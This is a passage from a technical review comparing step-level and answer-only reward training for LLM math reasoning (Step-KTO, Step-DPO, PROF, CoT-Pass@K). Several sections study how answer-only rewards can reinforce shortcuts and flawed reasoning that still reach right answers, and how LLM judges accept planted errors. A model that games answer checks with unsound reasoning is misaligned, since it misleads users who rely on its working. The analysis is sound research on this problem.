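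Lin and colleagues say that Step-DPO needs substantial computation and that Step-KTO is efficient, but they give no figures for either. Their version of Step-DPO used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct both to find the errors and to resample, which takes more computation than resampling with an 8-billion-parameter policy. KTO also needs a little extra computation, because it must run the mismatched texts through the model to estimate the reference point. Step-KTO probably does need less computation than Step-DPO, but the difference may be small on problems that the model can often solve.

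Pair methods also lose data on hard problems. Lin and colleagues dropped questions that the model had not solved within eight attempts, which would happen about two-thirds of the time for a question with a 5% success rate. In *Beyond Step Pruning*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each question in Step-DPO's training data 16 times. The model solved about 76% of the questions in at least half of its attempts, so the data leans towards problems that were already fairly easy for that model.

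Zhao and colleagues avoid resampling by taking the preferred step from a written reference solution. The rejected step is whatever the model writes next after the same opening. This method provides pairs even for problems the model never solves, and they deliberately choose such problems. But the model's next step may be valid, in which case the pair teaches it to prefer one correct step to another. The preferred step also comes from outside the model, and Lai and colleagues found such text less useful than text the model writes itself.

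A pair takes more work to produce than a single label, but it also shows the policy what to write instead at the point where it went wrong. A negative label only lowers the probability of one step, and the freed probability can go to any other continuation, including another mistake. Step-KTO also reinforces good steps, but these often come from solutions that took a different route, so they may not show how to continue from the same point.

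Single labels have a clear advantage when a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step, because a judge can mark that step regardless of the final answer. Step-DPO's pipeline never examines such solutions. But the judge has more to do in Step-KTO. Step-DPO needs only the position of the first error, while Step-KTO also trains on verdicts about the steps after it, which are harder to define.

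## Do step labels beat answer-only labels in direct comparisons?

The best way to test step labels is to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the labels, and then compare both their answers and their reasoning. Most papers on step-level training compare only the answers. Two studies, a 2022 comparison on grade-school problems and the Step-KTO paper, also checked the reasoning. In both, yes-or-no labels on steps made little measurable difference to the reasoning, though neither study was large enough to detect a small effect.

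### Grade-school problems and human raters

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step labels with answer-only labels on GSM8K's word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions started with only five worked examples in the prompt, while others first learned to imitate the roughly 7,100 written solutions in the training set.

Most versions then went through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions, a rule selects good ones, and the model trains to imitate them. The researchers tried three rules:

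- Keep solutions with the right final answer.
- Keep the solution that scores highest with an outcome reward model, which is trained to predict after each step whether the solution will end in the right answer.
- Build a solution one step at a time, each time taking the best of 96 candidate steps according to a PRM trained on human step labels.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. In the table, "reasoning errors" is the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

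| Starting point | Selection rule in training | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions | Right final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions | PRM with human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

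Among the three models that started from written solutions, the selection rule barely mattered, since their reasoning error rates differ by less than 0.5 percentage points. The gap between the first row (12.4%) and the last (3.8%) is much larger and seems to favor step labels, but those two models also had different starting points, so the labels may not explain all of it.

An even closer comparison leaves out reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues used the model that had only imitated written solutions and changed only the reward model that picked among its 96 attempts at each problem. The selected solutions had reasoning errors 4.4% of the time with an outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process reward model (PRM), a difference of about two solutions in 200.

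Uesato and colleagues count written solutions as process feedback, since a model that imitates a full solution learns the steps as well as the answer. They conclude that a low rate of reasoning errors requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. The data support this, but they are weak evidence for yes-or-no labels in particular. Written solutions and a reward model for choosing among attempts accounted for most of the reduction in reasoning errors. When a majority vote replaced the reward model, the answer-trained model had a reasoning error rate of 19.8% if it started from five examples and 12.1% if it started from written solutions.

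In one solution, the answer-trained, five-example model reached the correct answer despite a false step. The task was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

### How firm are the 2022 numbers?

The ranges in the table are wide because the two people who rated each solution often disagreed. The low end of a range counts solutions that both raters flagged, and the high end counts those that at least one flagged. For the model in the first row, both raters flagged about 4 of the 200 solutions, while at least one flagged about 46. Overall, raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

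If one rater's objection is enough to count against a solution, the rates in the first and last rows are 22.8% and 7.1%, a difference far too large to be chance. If both raters must object, the counts are about four solutions and one, which are too small to show whether the rows differ. The models that started from written solutions therefore probably do have an advantage, but its size depends on how strict the raters were.

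The kind of feedback mattered less for final answers. With a majority vote and no reward model, the answer-trained model that started from five examples got 23.5% of problems wrong, and the model trained to imitate written solutions got 22.3% wrong. The answer-trained model needed one to four human-supplied tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which were not in the training data, all the models got between 63% and 68% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

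### Outcome reward models that agree with step labels

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well for a model trained only on labels from final answers. Using it as the selection rule cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5% for models that started from five examples. To investigate, Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with both kinds of label on 913 steps. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time.

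They suggest that recognising a valid step is easier for the model than working out the final answer and checking against that. Part of the difference arises simply because a solution that eventually fails usually starts with valid steps, and a judge that approves those steps will agree with the step labels and disagree with the answer-based ones. But this can't explain the results for final steps, where the two kinds of label differ only if the answer is right and the working is wrong. The outcome reward model agreed more with the step labels there too, so it must have rejected most of the solutions that had right answers but wrong working.

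Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because wrong steps in grade-school mathematics rarely lead to the right answer. ProcessBench showed that they often do on Olympiad-level problems, where a model trained on answer labels therefore learns much less about which steps are correct.

### Does Step-KTO solve more problems?

Step-KTO keeps KTO's loss for the final answer and adds a loss for each judged step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the step labels fairly well. Lin and colleagues tested both on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on two American math contests, AMC23 and AIME24. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

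| Model and training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, start | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| KTO, three rounds | 60.6 | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Step-KTO, three rounds | 63.2 | 47.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, start | 74.6 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| KTO, one round | 75.6 | 55.0 | 13.3 |
| Step-KTO, one round | 76.2 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, start | 75.8 | 57.5 | 26.7 |
| KTO, one round | 78.6 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
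| Step-KTO, one round | 79.6 | 70.0 | 30.0 |

The dramatic-looking contest results come from small test sets, with only 40 problems in AMC23 and 30 in AIME24. The 8B model's 12.5-point lead on AMC23 is a difference of five problems. Its score there also fell from 35.0% to 22.5% after the first round of Step-KTO, then rose to 47.5% after the third.

On MATH-500, the 8B model solved 316 problems with Step-KTO and 303 with KTO. This 2.6-point difference is well within the rough 95% margin of 6 points for two samples of this size. The better evidence is that Step-KTO beat KTO in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other, solving 36 more problems in 1,710 attempts. The pattern was the same when a vote over eight solutions decided each answer. The comparisons aren't independent, because three related models attempted the same 570 problems, but a small gain in accuracy seems likely.

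The comparison with Step-DPO, which trains on pairs of steps, covers only the first round on the 8B model. Step-DPO solved 56.8% of MATH-500 and Step-KTO 59.4%, a difference of 13 problems. On AMC23, Step-DPO did better, with 27.5% against Step-KTO's 22.5%. IRPO, which trains on pairs of whole solutions chosen by their final answers, scored 58.2% on MATH-500 in its first round, so step labels didn't put Step-DPO ahead of every answer-only method. Lin and colleagues describe Step-DPO's gains as limited, but they report no second or third round for it. IRPO got worse in later rounds and KTO got better, so one round is a poor guide to how Step-DPO would have finished.

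### Does Step-KTO make the working sounder?

To assess the reasoning, Lin and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, look for the first error in each of the 8B model's MATH-500 solutions that reached the correct answer. They publish only percentages, so the counts below assume one greedy solution per problem. Under that assumption, every published percentage matches a whole number of solutions.

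| Round | KTO: flawed among correct | Share | Step-KTO: flawed among correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73 of 267 | 27.3% | 73 of 267 | 27.3% |
| 1 | 69 of 281 | 24.6% | 68 of 297 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 67 of 297 | 22.6% | 66 of 318 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 64 of 303 | 21.1% | 63 of 316 | 19.9% |

After three rounds, the share of correct solutions with a detected error had fallen by 7.4 points with Step-KTO and by 6.2 points with KTO, which used no step labels. Answer-only training therefore produced about five-sixths of the improvement.

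Among solutions that reached the correct answer, Step-KTO had one fewer flawed solution than KTO in every round. Its percentage of flawed solutions was lower mostly because it solved more problems. If it had solved only 303 problems, as KTO did, its 63 flawed solutions would have made up 20.8%, 0.3 points below KTO.

The two methods also produced similar numbers of flawed solutions when they solved the same number of problems. Step-KTO solved 297 problems after one round, with 68 flawed solutions, and KTO solved 297 after two rounds, with 67. On this evidence, the step labels may have helped the model improve faster without making its working any sounder than KTO's at the same accuracy.

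Chance could easily account for the remaining difference of 1.2 points. For two independent samples, with flawed shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> among *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> correct solutions, a rough 95% margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.211\times0.789}{303}+\frac{0.199\times0.801}{316}}\approx 0.064,$$

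or 6.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with Step-KTO being anywhere from 7.6 points better than KTO to 5.2 points worse. By the same calculation, KTO's own drop of 6.2 points from the starting model has a margin of 7.1, so even that is not certain. Step-KTO's drop of 7.4 points just exceeds its margin of 6.9.

Lin and colleagues' results don't show that Step-KTO significantly improves the quality of the steps compared with answer-only KTO. They claim a significant improvement in the abstract of their January 2025 preprint and again in the version published at a workshop that November, and this claim is defensible if the comparison is with the starting model.

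### A more favourable way to count

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how many problems a model solves. A model that solved ten problems perfectly and failed the other 490 would score 0%, the best possible score. The verified pass rate avoids this by measuring the share of all problems for which at least one sampled solution has a correct answer and reasoning judged sound.

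With one solution per problem, the verified pass rate on MATH-500 was 38.8% before training (194 problems), 47.8% after KTO (239) and 50.6% after Step-KTO (253). Step-KTO leads KTO by 14 problems, or 2.8 points. The verified pass rate is probably the fairest measure for someone who wants correct solutions with sound working, and it favours Step-KTO more than the share of flawed solutions does. But the margin of error on the difference is about 6.2 points, so this lead could also be due to chance.

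Both models attempted the same problems, so a paired analysis of the same data might settle the question. It would count only the problems where one model had a clean solution and the other did not. A lead of 14 would be statistically significant if there were at most 50 such problems, for example 32 in Step-KTO's favour and 18 in KTO's. There could well be more than 50, because each model has clean solutions to only about half the problems. Counting them would require the judge's verdict on each problem.

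### How much depends on the judge?

All of these verdicts come from one judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, on one benchmark. They cover only the 8B model, and Lin and colleagues did not publish this table for the two 70B models. QwQ did not supply the training labels, though, so the 8B model could not have learned QwQ's particular blind spots from Step-KTO training.

A judge's mistakes can hide a real difference. Suppose that a share *p* of correct solutions is flawed, and that the judge flags a share *t* of the flawed ones and a share *u* of the sound ones. It will then report a flawed share of

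$$u+(t-u)\,p.$$

If *t* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.1 for both methods, the measured difference is 70% of the true one, so the reported 1.2 points would correspond to a true gap of 1.7 points. That gap would still be small, and the margin of error would grow in the same proportion.

The overall level of flaws is also uncertain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid working were extremely rare on the same 500 problems, across several models. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each solution with a reference solution. The paper argues that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning is unlikely to reach the right one. Such rarity is hard to reconcile with the 18.8% that ProcessBench's human experts found on MATH, and a judge that sees the reference may be too lenient when the answers match. QwQ, however, flags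 slips that a model corrects in the next sentence, so the true share of seriously flawed solutions may be well below 20%.

Step labels could in principle correct many of the errors that answer-only labels make. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct. An answer-only reward treats those wrong steps as correct and those correct steps as wrong.

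Step-KTO may have missed much of this because its judge had lenient instructions and it skipped problems that the model always solved. The small effect in the table is therefore weak evidence about how much a stricter judge could help if it were applied to every correct solution.

### Later methods

Many papers on later step-level methods report only accuracy, which usually improves. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.5% over six benchmarks with pairs of whole solutions, 53.7% with pairs of steps, and 55.0% when they kept only the most useful steps. *PRIME* (2026) reports that adding a check of the reasoning to an answer-only reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the gain to fewer rewards for lucky guesses. That may be right, but accuracy can rise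 without the reasoning becoming sounder, as the Step-KTO counts suggest.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how often mathematics solutions with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. Their method, PROF, keeps the answer-only reward unchanged and uses a process reward model (PRM) to choose which solutions to train on. The model generates more solutions than training requires, and among those with correct answers, PROF keeps the ones with the highest average step scores.

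Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models' test solutions that had correct final answers, and found flaws in 8% with answer-only training and 6% with PROF. At these rates, a two-point gap would exceed the 95% margin of error only with about 1,250 or more audited solutions from each model. Average accuracy rose from 49.9% with answer-only training to 51.7% with PROF.

Before reinforcement learning, Claude had found flaws in 26% of the same base model's correct solutions. If the figures are comparable, answer-only training lowered that rate by 18 percentage points, and the step scores lowered it by another 2. Step-KTO showed the same pattern with a different model, training method and judge.

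The filter only partly separates flawed solutions from sound ones. Ye and colleagues report that, in a test on the base model's output, it removed 66% of the flawed solutions with right answers while discarding half of all solutions with right answers. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. By these figures, filtering lowered the flawed share of right-answer training examples from 26% to about 18%, so the model still learned from many flawed solutions.

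They also report that PROF's steps had Monte Carlo scores 9 to 37 points higher than the answer-trained model's steps, depending on the benchmark. However, a higher Monte Carlo score doesn't show that a step is valid.

The largest measured benefit comes from outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A PRM judged whether each step was logical and supported by the retrieved text, and those judgments helped to choose the preferred step in each training pair. Of the model's 474 correct answers, 127 (26.8%) had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 180 of 447 (40.3%) for a version that built its training pairs from final answers alone. The gap is 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.

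This shows that step verdicts can reduce flawed successes, but the steps were very different from those in a mathematical argument. About 71% of the steps in the PRM's training data were searches and 28% were answers. A search could be judged bad for being vague or repeating a failed attempt, and these faults are easier to notice than a gap in a proof. When Claude Opus 4.7 rechecked a sample of the training labels, it agreed with the original judge on 91% of answer steps but only 56% of the 50 pure reasoning steps, barely better than chance.

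The effect on accuracy was also less stable. Kim and colleagues varied the weight on the PRM's verdicts and measured the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference. This share was 32.7% without the PRM. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, it was 34.5%, 31.4% and 33.4%. The headline result uses the best weight, 0.3, and a weight of 0.5 did worse than using no PRM.

Kim and colleagues also tried KTO in place of DPO, a test that bears more directly on Step-KTO. KTO averaged 28.0%, against 34.5% for DPO and 30.2% for imitating the preferred steps. They conclude that comparing a good step with a bad one is essential. But this was not quite a fair test of single labels, because the KTO run used a quarter of the learning rate and its labels came from splitting the preference pairs, so a "good" step might only have been the better of two bad ones. The run also lacked Step-KTO's separate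 loss for the final answer.

In the smallest of these studies, step rewards may have made the model's reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution. The model trained on this reward alone solved 63.7% of the test problems, while the model trained on an answer-only reward solved 53.8%. But on 45 questions where they also examined the reasoning, the step-trained model produced 10 valid chains and the answer-trained model produced 18. They report the opposite in their abstract, where they write that step rewards improved validity.

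A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer beat the answer-only reward on both accuracy (61.1%) and valid chains (27 of 45). It produced nine more valid chains, but that lead is about the size of the margin of error, so a larger sample would be needed to confirm the difference.

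## Why does answer-only training improve the steps at all?

Training on answers alone produced most of the improvement in reasoning in the Step-KTO comparison, probably because invalid methods usually give wrong answers. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so an answer check rewards it as much as dividing the top and bottom by 16. But cancelling a shared digit gives the wrong answer for most other fractions, so a model that relies on it loses reward on them.

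*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem about group-relative training.

### The theorem

Suppose a policy writes many solutions to one problem, and a share *p* of them have sound chains, meaning chains that are both accurate and complete. Sound chains reach the right answer with probability *a*, and unsound ones with probability *b*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so in a large group its mean and standard deviation are

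$$\mu=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Averaged over the sound chains and over the unsound ones, the group-relative advantage comes to

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}}=\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}=-\frac{p(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

If *a* is greater than *b*, the first average is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound chains more common, although the reward depends only on the answer.

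The table shows the results for *a* = 0.9 and two values of *b*. In the first four rows, half of the chains are sound.

| | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of a sound chain | +0.61 | +0.14 |
| Average advantage of an unsound chain | −0.61 | −0.14 |
| Advantage of any chain with a right answer | +0.82 | +0.42 |
| Advantage of any chain with a wrong answer | −1.22 | −2.38 |
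| Flawed share of correct solutions, half of chains sound | 25% | 47% |
| Flawed share of correct solutions, 80% of chains sound | 8% | 18% |

With *b* at 0.3, an unsound chain that reaches the right answer earns +0.82, the same as a sound one. Sound chains earn more on average only because nine in ten of them reach the right answer, compared with three in ten unsound chains. If training raises the share of sound chains from 50% to 80%, the share of right answers that come from unsound chains falls from 25% to about 8%.

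When *b* is 0.8, shortcuts usually succeed, and the average advantage of a sound chain is less than a quarter as large. At the start of training, almost half of the solutions with correct answers have flawed reasoning, and the pressure to replace them is weak.

### What the average hides

The derivation applies to any property that makes a right answer more likely, not just sound logic. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training. Answer-only training favours soundness and length to the extent that each predicts right answers.

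Training can also reinforce a bad method even when unsound chains do badly on average. Suppose that half of the chains are sound, a tenth use a shortcut that always works on this problem, and the other four-tenths are muddled and reach the answer one time in eight. The unsound chains still succeed 30% of the time, so their average advantage is still −0.61. But every shortcut solution gets an advantage of +0.82, compared with an average of +0.61 for sound chains. As training removes the muddled chains, the shortcut makes up more of the unsound ones, and their success rate, *b*, rises towards 1. Once *b* passes 0.9, training on this problem favours unsound chains.

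Wen and colleagues expect *b* to fall during training, as coincidental links between bad reasoning and right answers weaken. But they accept that their assumption may not always hold, and that training could then reinforce a model's existing biases. They suggest human feedback, or guidance from solutions the model didn't write, as possible remedies.

### Does training add ability?

The theorem contributed to a debate that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started two months earlier in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after answer-only training using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled solutions has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the versions before this training) caught up with and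 then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved. They conclude that answer-only training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones, an effect researchers call "sharpening". Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@*k* at every *k* they tested.

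Sharpening would be enough to explain why the steps improve. In the theorem, training reinforces sound chains that the model already produces, making them more common. If *p* is zero, there are none to reinforce.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@*k* gives credit for luck. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection and proposes counting only the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. This measure requires no judge, but it would still count problems that the model solves reliably by a shortcut.

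### Counting only sound solutions

CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues' alternative, is the verified pass rate with *K* attempts at each problem. If *D* of the *G* solutions sampled for a problem have a right answer and approved reasoning, the chance that *K* of them, drawn at random, include at least one such solution is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained only on answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution three times. They reported results under three voting rules: approval in at least one reading, in most, or in all three.

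On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@*k*, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@*K* at every *K* up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended.

The evidence from the other benchmarks was weaker. The gains were less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already produce approved solutions within a few attempts, because the problems were either easy for it or ones it had seen before. There was no gain on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, since the training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers.

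Some of the base model's successes look like luck. On an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, misplaced its centre, and still got the right answer, 480. On an AIME 2025 problem, it wrote a program that solved the wrong equation, then presented the correct answer, 259, as the program's output.

But luck doesn't explain all of them. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The AIME samples are tiny, but they show that a base model can sometimes solve even its hardest problems with sound reasoning.

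### Can the judge tell?

The AIME result depends on the 8-billion-parameter judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this judge and two larger ones on 720 solutions by two newer Qwen models, all with right answers. They made small edits to each solution and recorded how often the judges accepted the edited version.

| Edit | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
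|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Final answer changed at the end only | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle had no detectable effect on any of the judges. The two larger judges rejected most solutions whose final answer no longer matched the working, but were more lenient when the same wrong number appeared throughout. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

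This is a serious weakness. However, a single altered number may look like a typo, and the test doesn't show that the judge would miss a conceptual mistake such as treating a rhombus as a square. Leniency can't explain the gap on AIME. A lenient judge would approve some of the base model's lucky guesses, and at *K* = 1,024 a problem counts as solved with a single approval, so leniency should have narrowed the gap. The judge could have widened it only by judging the base model's writing style more harshly, and the edits don't test for that.

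The metric also adds little for newer models. Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but by only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The Qwen3.6 judge approved 62% of correct solutions from the older models and 95% from the newer ones. Because the judge misses planted errors, its approval rates don't show whether newer models reason more soundly or just write more convincingly.

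### The debate since 2025

Coding problems don't require a judge of the reasoning, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. In the conference version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with answer-only rewards beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even with up to 1,024 attempts. For a second trained model, the lead with many attempts came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on code with other models, so the result seems to depend on the training recipe and the difficulty of the test.

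*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain the conflict by following individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. But as training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more problems that it had once solved. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

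Two other papers give theoretical reasons for the losses and the limits:

- *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as a shift of probability between strategies that many problems share. It proves that once different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises average single-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning give no signal, because the model never gets them right. It argues that a suitable curriculum can get past this limit.

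Answer-only training now seems able to add ability sometimes, although much of its effect may still be sharpening, which makes the model more likely to produce reasoning it was already capable of. Either effect could improve the steps.

### What remained after 180 training steps

Wen and colleagues also repeated DAPO's training to see when the reasoning improved. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. Wen's team called a training question "easy" if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and "hard" otherwise. The same 8-billion-parameter judge then checked the reasoning.

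The share of correct solutions with approved reasoning rose from the start of training, for both easy and hard questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within 20 training steps, each with 16 model updates. The theorem predicts this early improvement.

After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of those correct responses. (Wen and colleagues plot this fraction but give no exact figure.) On hard questions, the share of correct answers rose faster than the share of those answers that had sound reasoning. Another answer-only run stalled similarly, with the flawed share staying near 30%.

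The theorem's formula explains why progress would stall. Suppose that 98% of the model's answers to a question are right and a fifth of its chains are unsound. Even if every sound chain reaches the right answer, 90% of the unsound ones must too, so *b* is at least 0.9. On a question the model always gets right, *b* is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't correct the remaining flaws. So if the judge's verdicts are roughly right, *b* was high on these easy questions late in training, contrary to what Wen and colleagues expected.

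They also measured the quality of the reasoning without a judge, by training other models to imitate solutions from different stages of the run. Models that imitated solutions produced after the training got better test results. This shows that the later solutions were more useful as examples, but it doesn't show that their steps were valid.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, warning that steps can fit together locally without making a valid solution. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K answers and had GPT-4o look for errors in the steps. On problems the model could solve both before and after training, more of its solutions were free of detected errors afterwards. This evidence of improvement is weak, because GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time.

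### When sound steps don't pay

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, examine step by step the assumption that *a* exceeds *b*. They define a step's task-advantage ratio as the probability of a right answer if the model takes that step, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Training on answers makes the step more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. They prove that training reaches a solution method that almost always succeeds if every correct step has a ratio of at least 1 + *m*, for some positive margin *m*, and every incorrect step has a ratio below 1. The number of updates needed grows at most with the square of the chain's length, and in proportion to 1 + 1/*m*.

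Barzilai and colleagues apply this to problems where each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by some factor. They think most reasoning problems are of this kind, since a mistake usually makes success less likely. If the factor is 0.3, the margin is at least 2.33. If it is 0.8, the guaranteed margin is only 0.25, and the bound on training time is 3.5 times as long.

Parity problems are at the other extreme. The model must discover which of *d* binary inputs affect the answer. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one input helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2<sup>*d*−1</sup>, or about one in 500,000 for 20 inputs. Learning from answers alone can then take exponentially long.

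In a smaller example, training settles on the wrong method. The prompt is the number 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more numbers, each 1 or 2. Writing "1, 1" is always accepted, "2, 2" is accepted only when the prompt is 1, and mixed pairs are never accepted. Suppose that before training, the model writes 1 with probability *q* at each step. It succeeds with probability *q* if it writes 1 first, because it must write 1 again, and with probability (1 − *q*)/2 if it writes 2 first. When *q* is below 1/3, writing 2 first is more likely to succeed, so training leads the model to write "2, 2" every time and succeed only half the time.

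This example also shows a gap in Wen and colleagues' argument. The chain "1, 1" always succeeds and the others succeed less often, so *a* is greater than *b* and the sound chain has a positive average advantage. It still becomes rarer, because the model produces "2, 2" more often than "1, 1", and each success with "2, 2" makes the number 2 more likely at both steps. Barzilai and colleagues train only on accepted solutions, but group-relative training has the same effect if *q* starts at 0.2. A positive average advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that sound chains become more common when updating on one chain also changes the probabilities of others, as it does in any language model.

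Real training can go wrong simply because a model may not need the chain. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. Its answers became more consistent, but it remained poor at producing the subsequence. On a scheduling task, however, the same kind of training also improved the full solution. With 256 attempts, the trained model found the exact schedule for about 64% of problems, compared with 14% for the base model. Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy can rise without any effect on the chain if a model can solve the task without one.

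### Do other problems correct a shortcut?

If a shortcut always gives the right answer on one problem, answer-only training can discourage it only through other problems. For example, cancelling the 6s correctly turns 16/64 into 1/4 but wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4. Training has to penalize the wrong answer on 26/64, and that has to make the model less likely to cancel digits on 16/64 as well.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found many problems where this kind of transfer was weak. It studied problems that a model initially solved in less than 10% of its attempts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 26% of these improved during training, but 30% stayed below 10% even though the model had sometimes been rewarded for right answers. When the model answered these "unlearnable" problems correctly, its steps were often incoherent or wrong.

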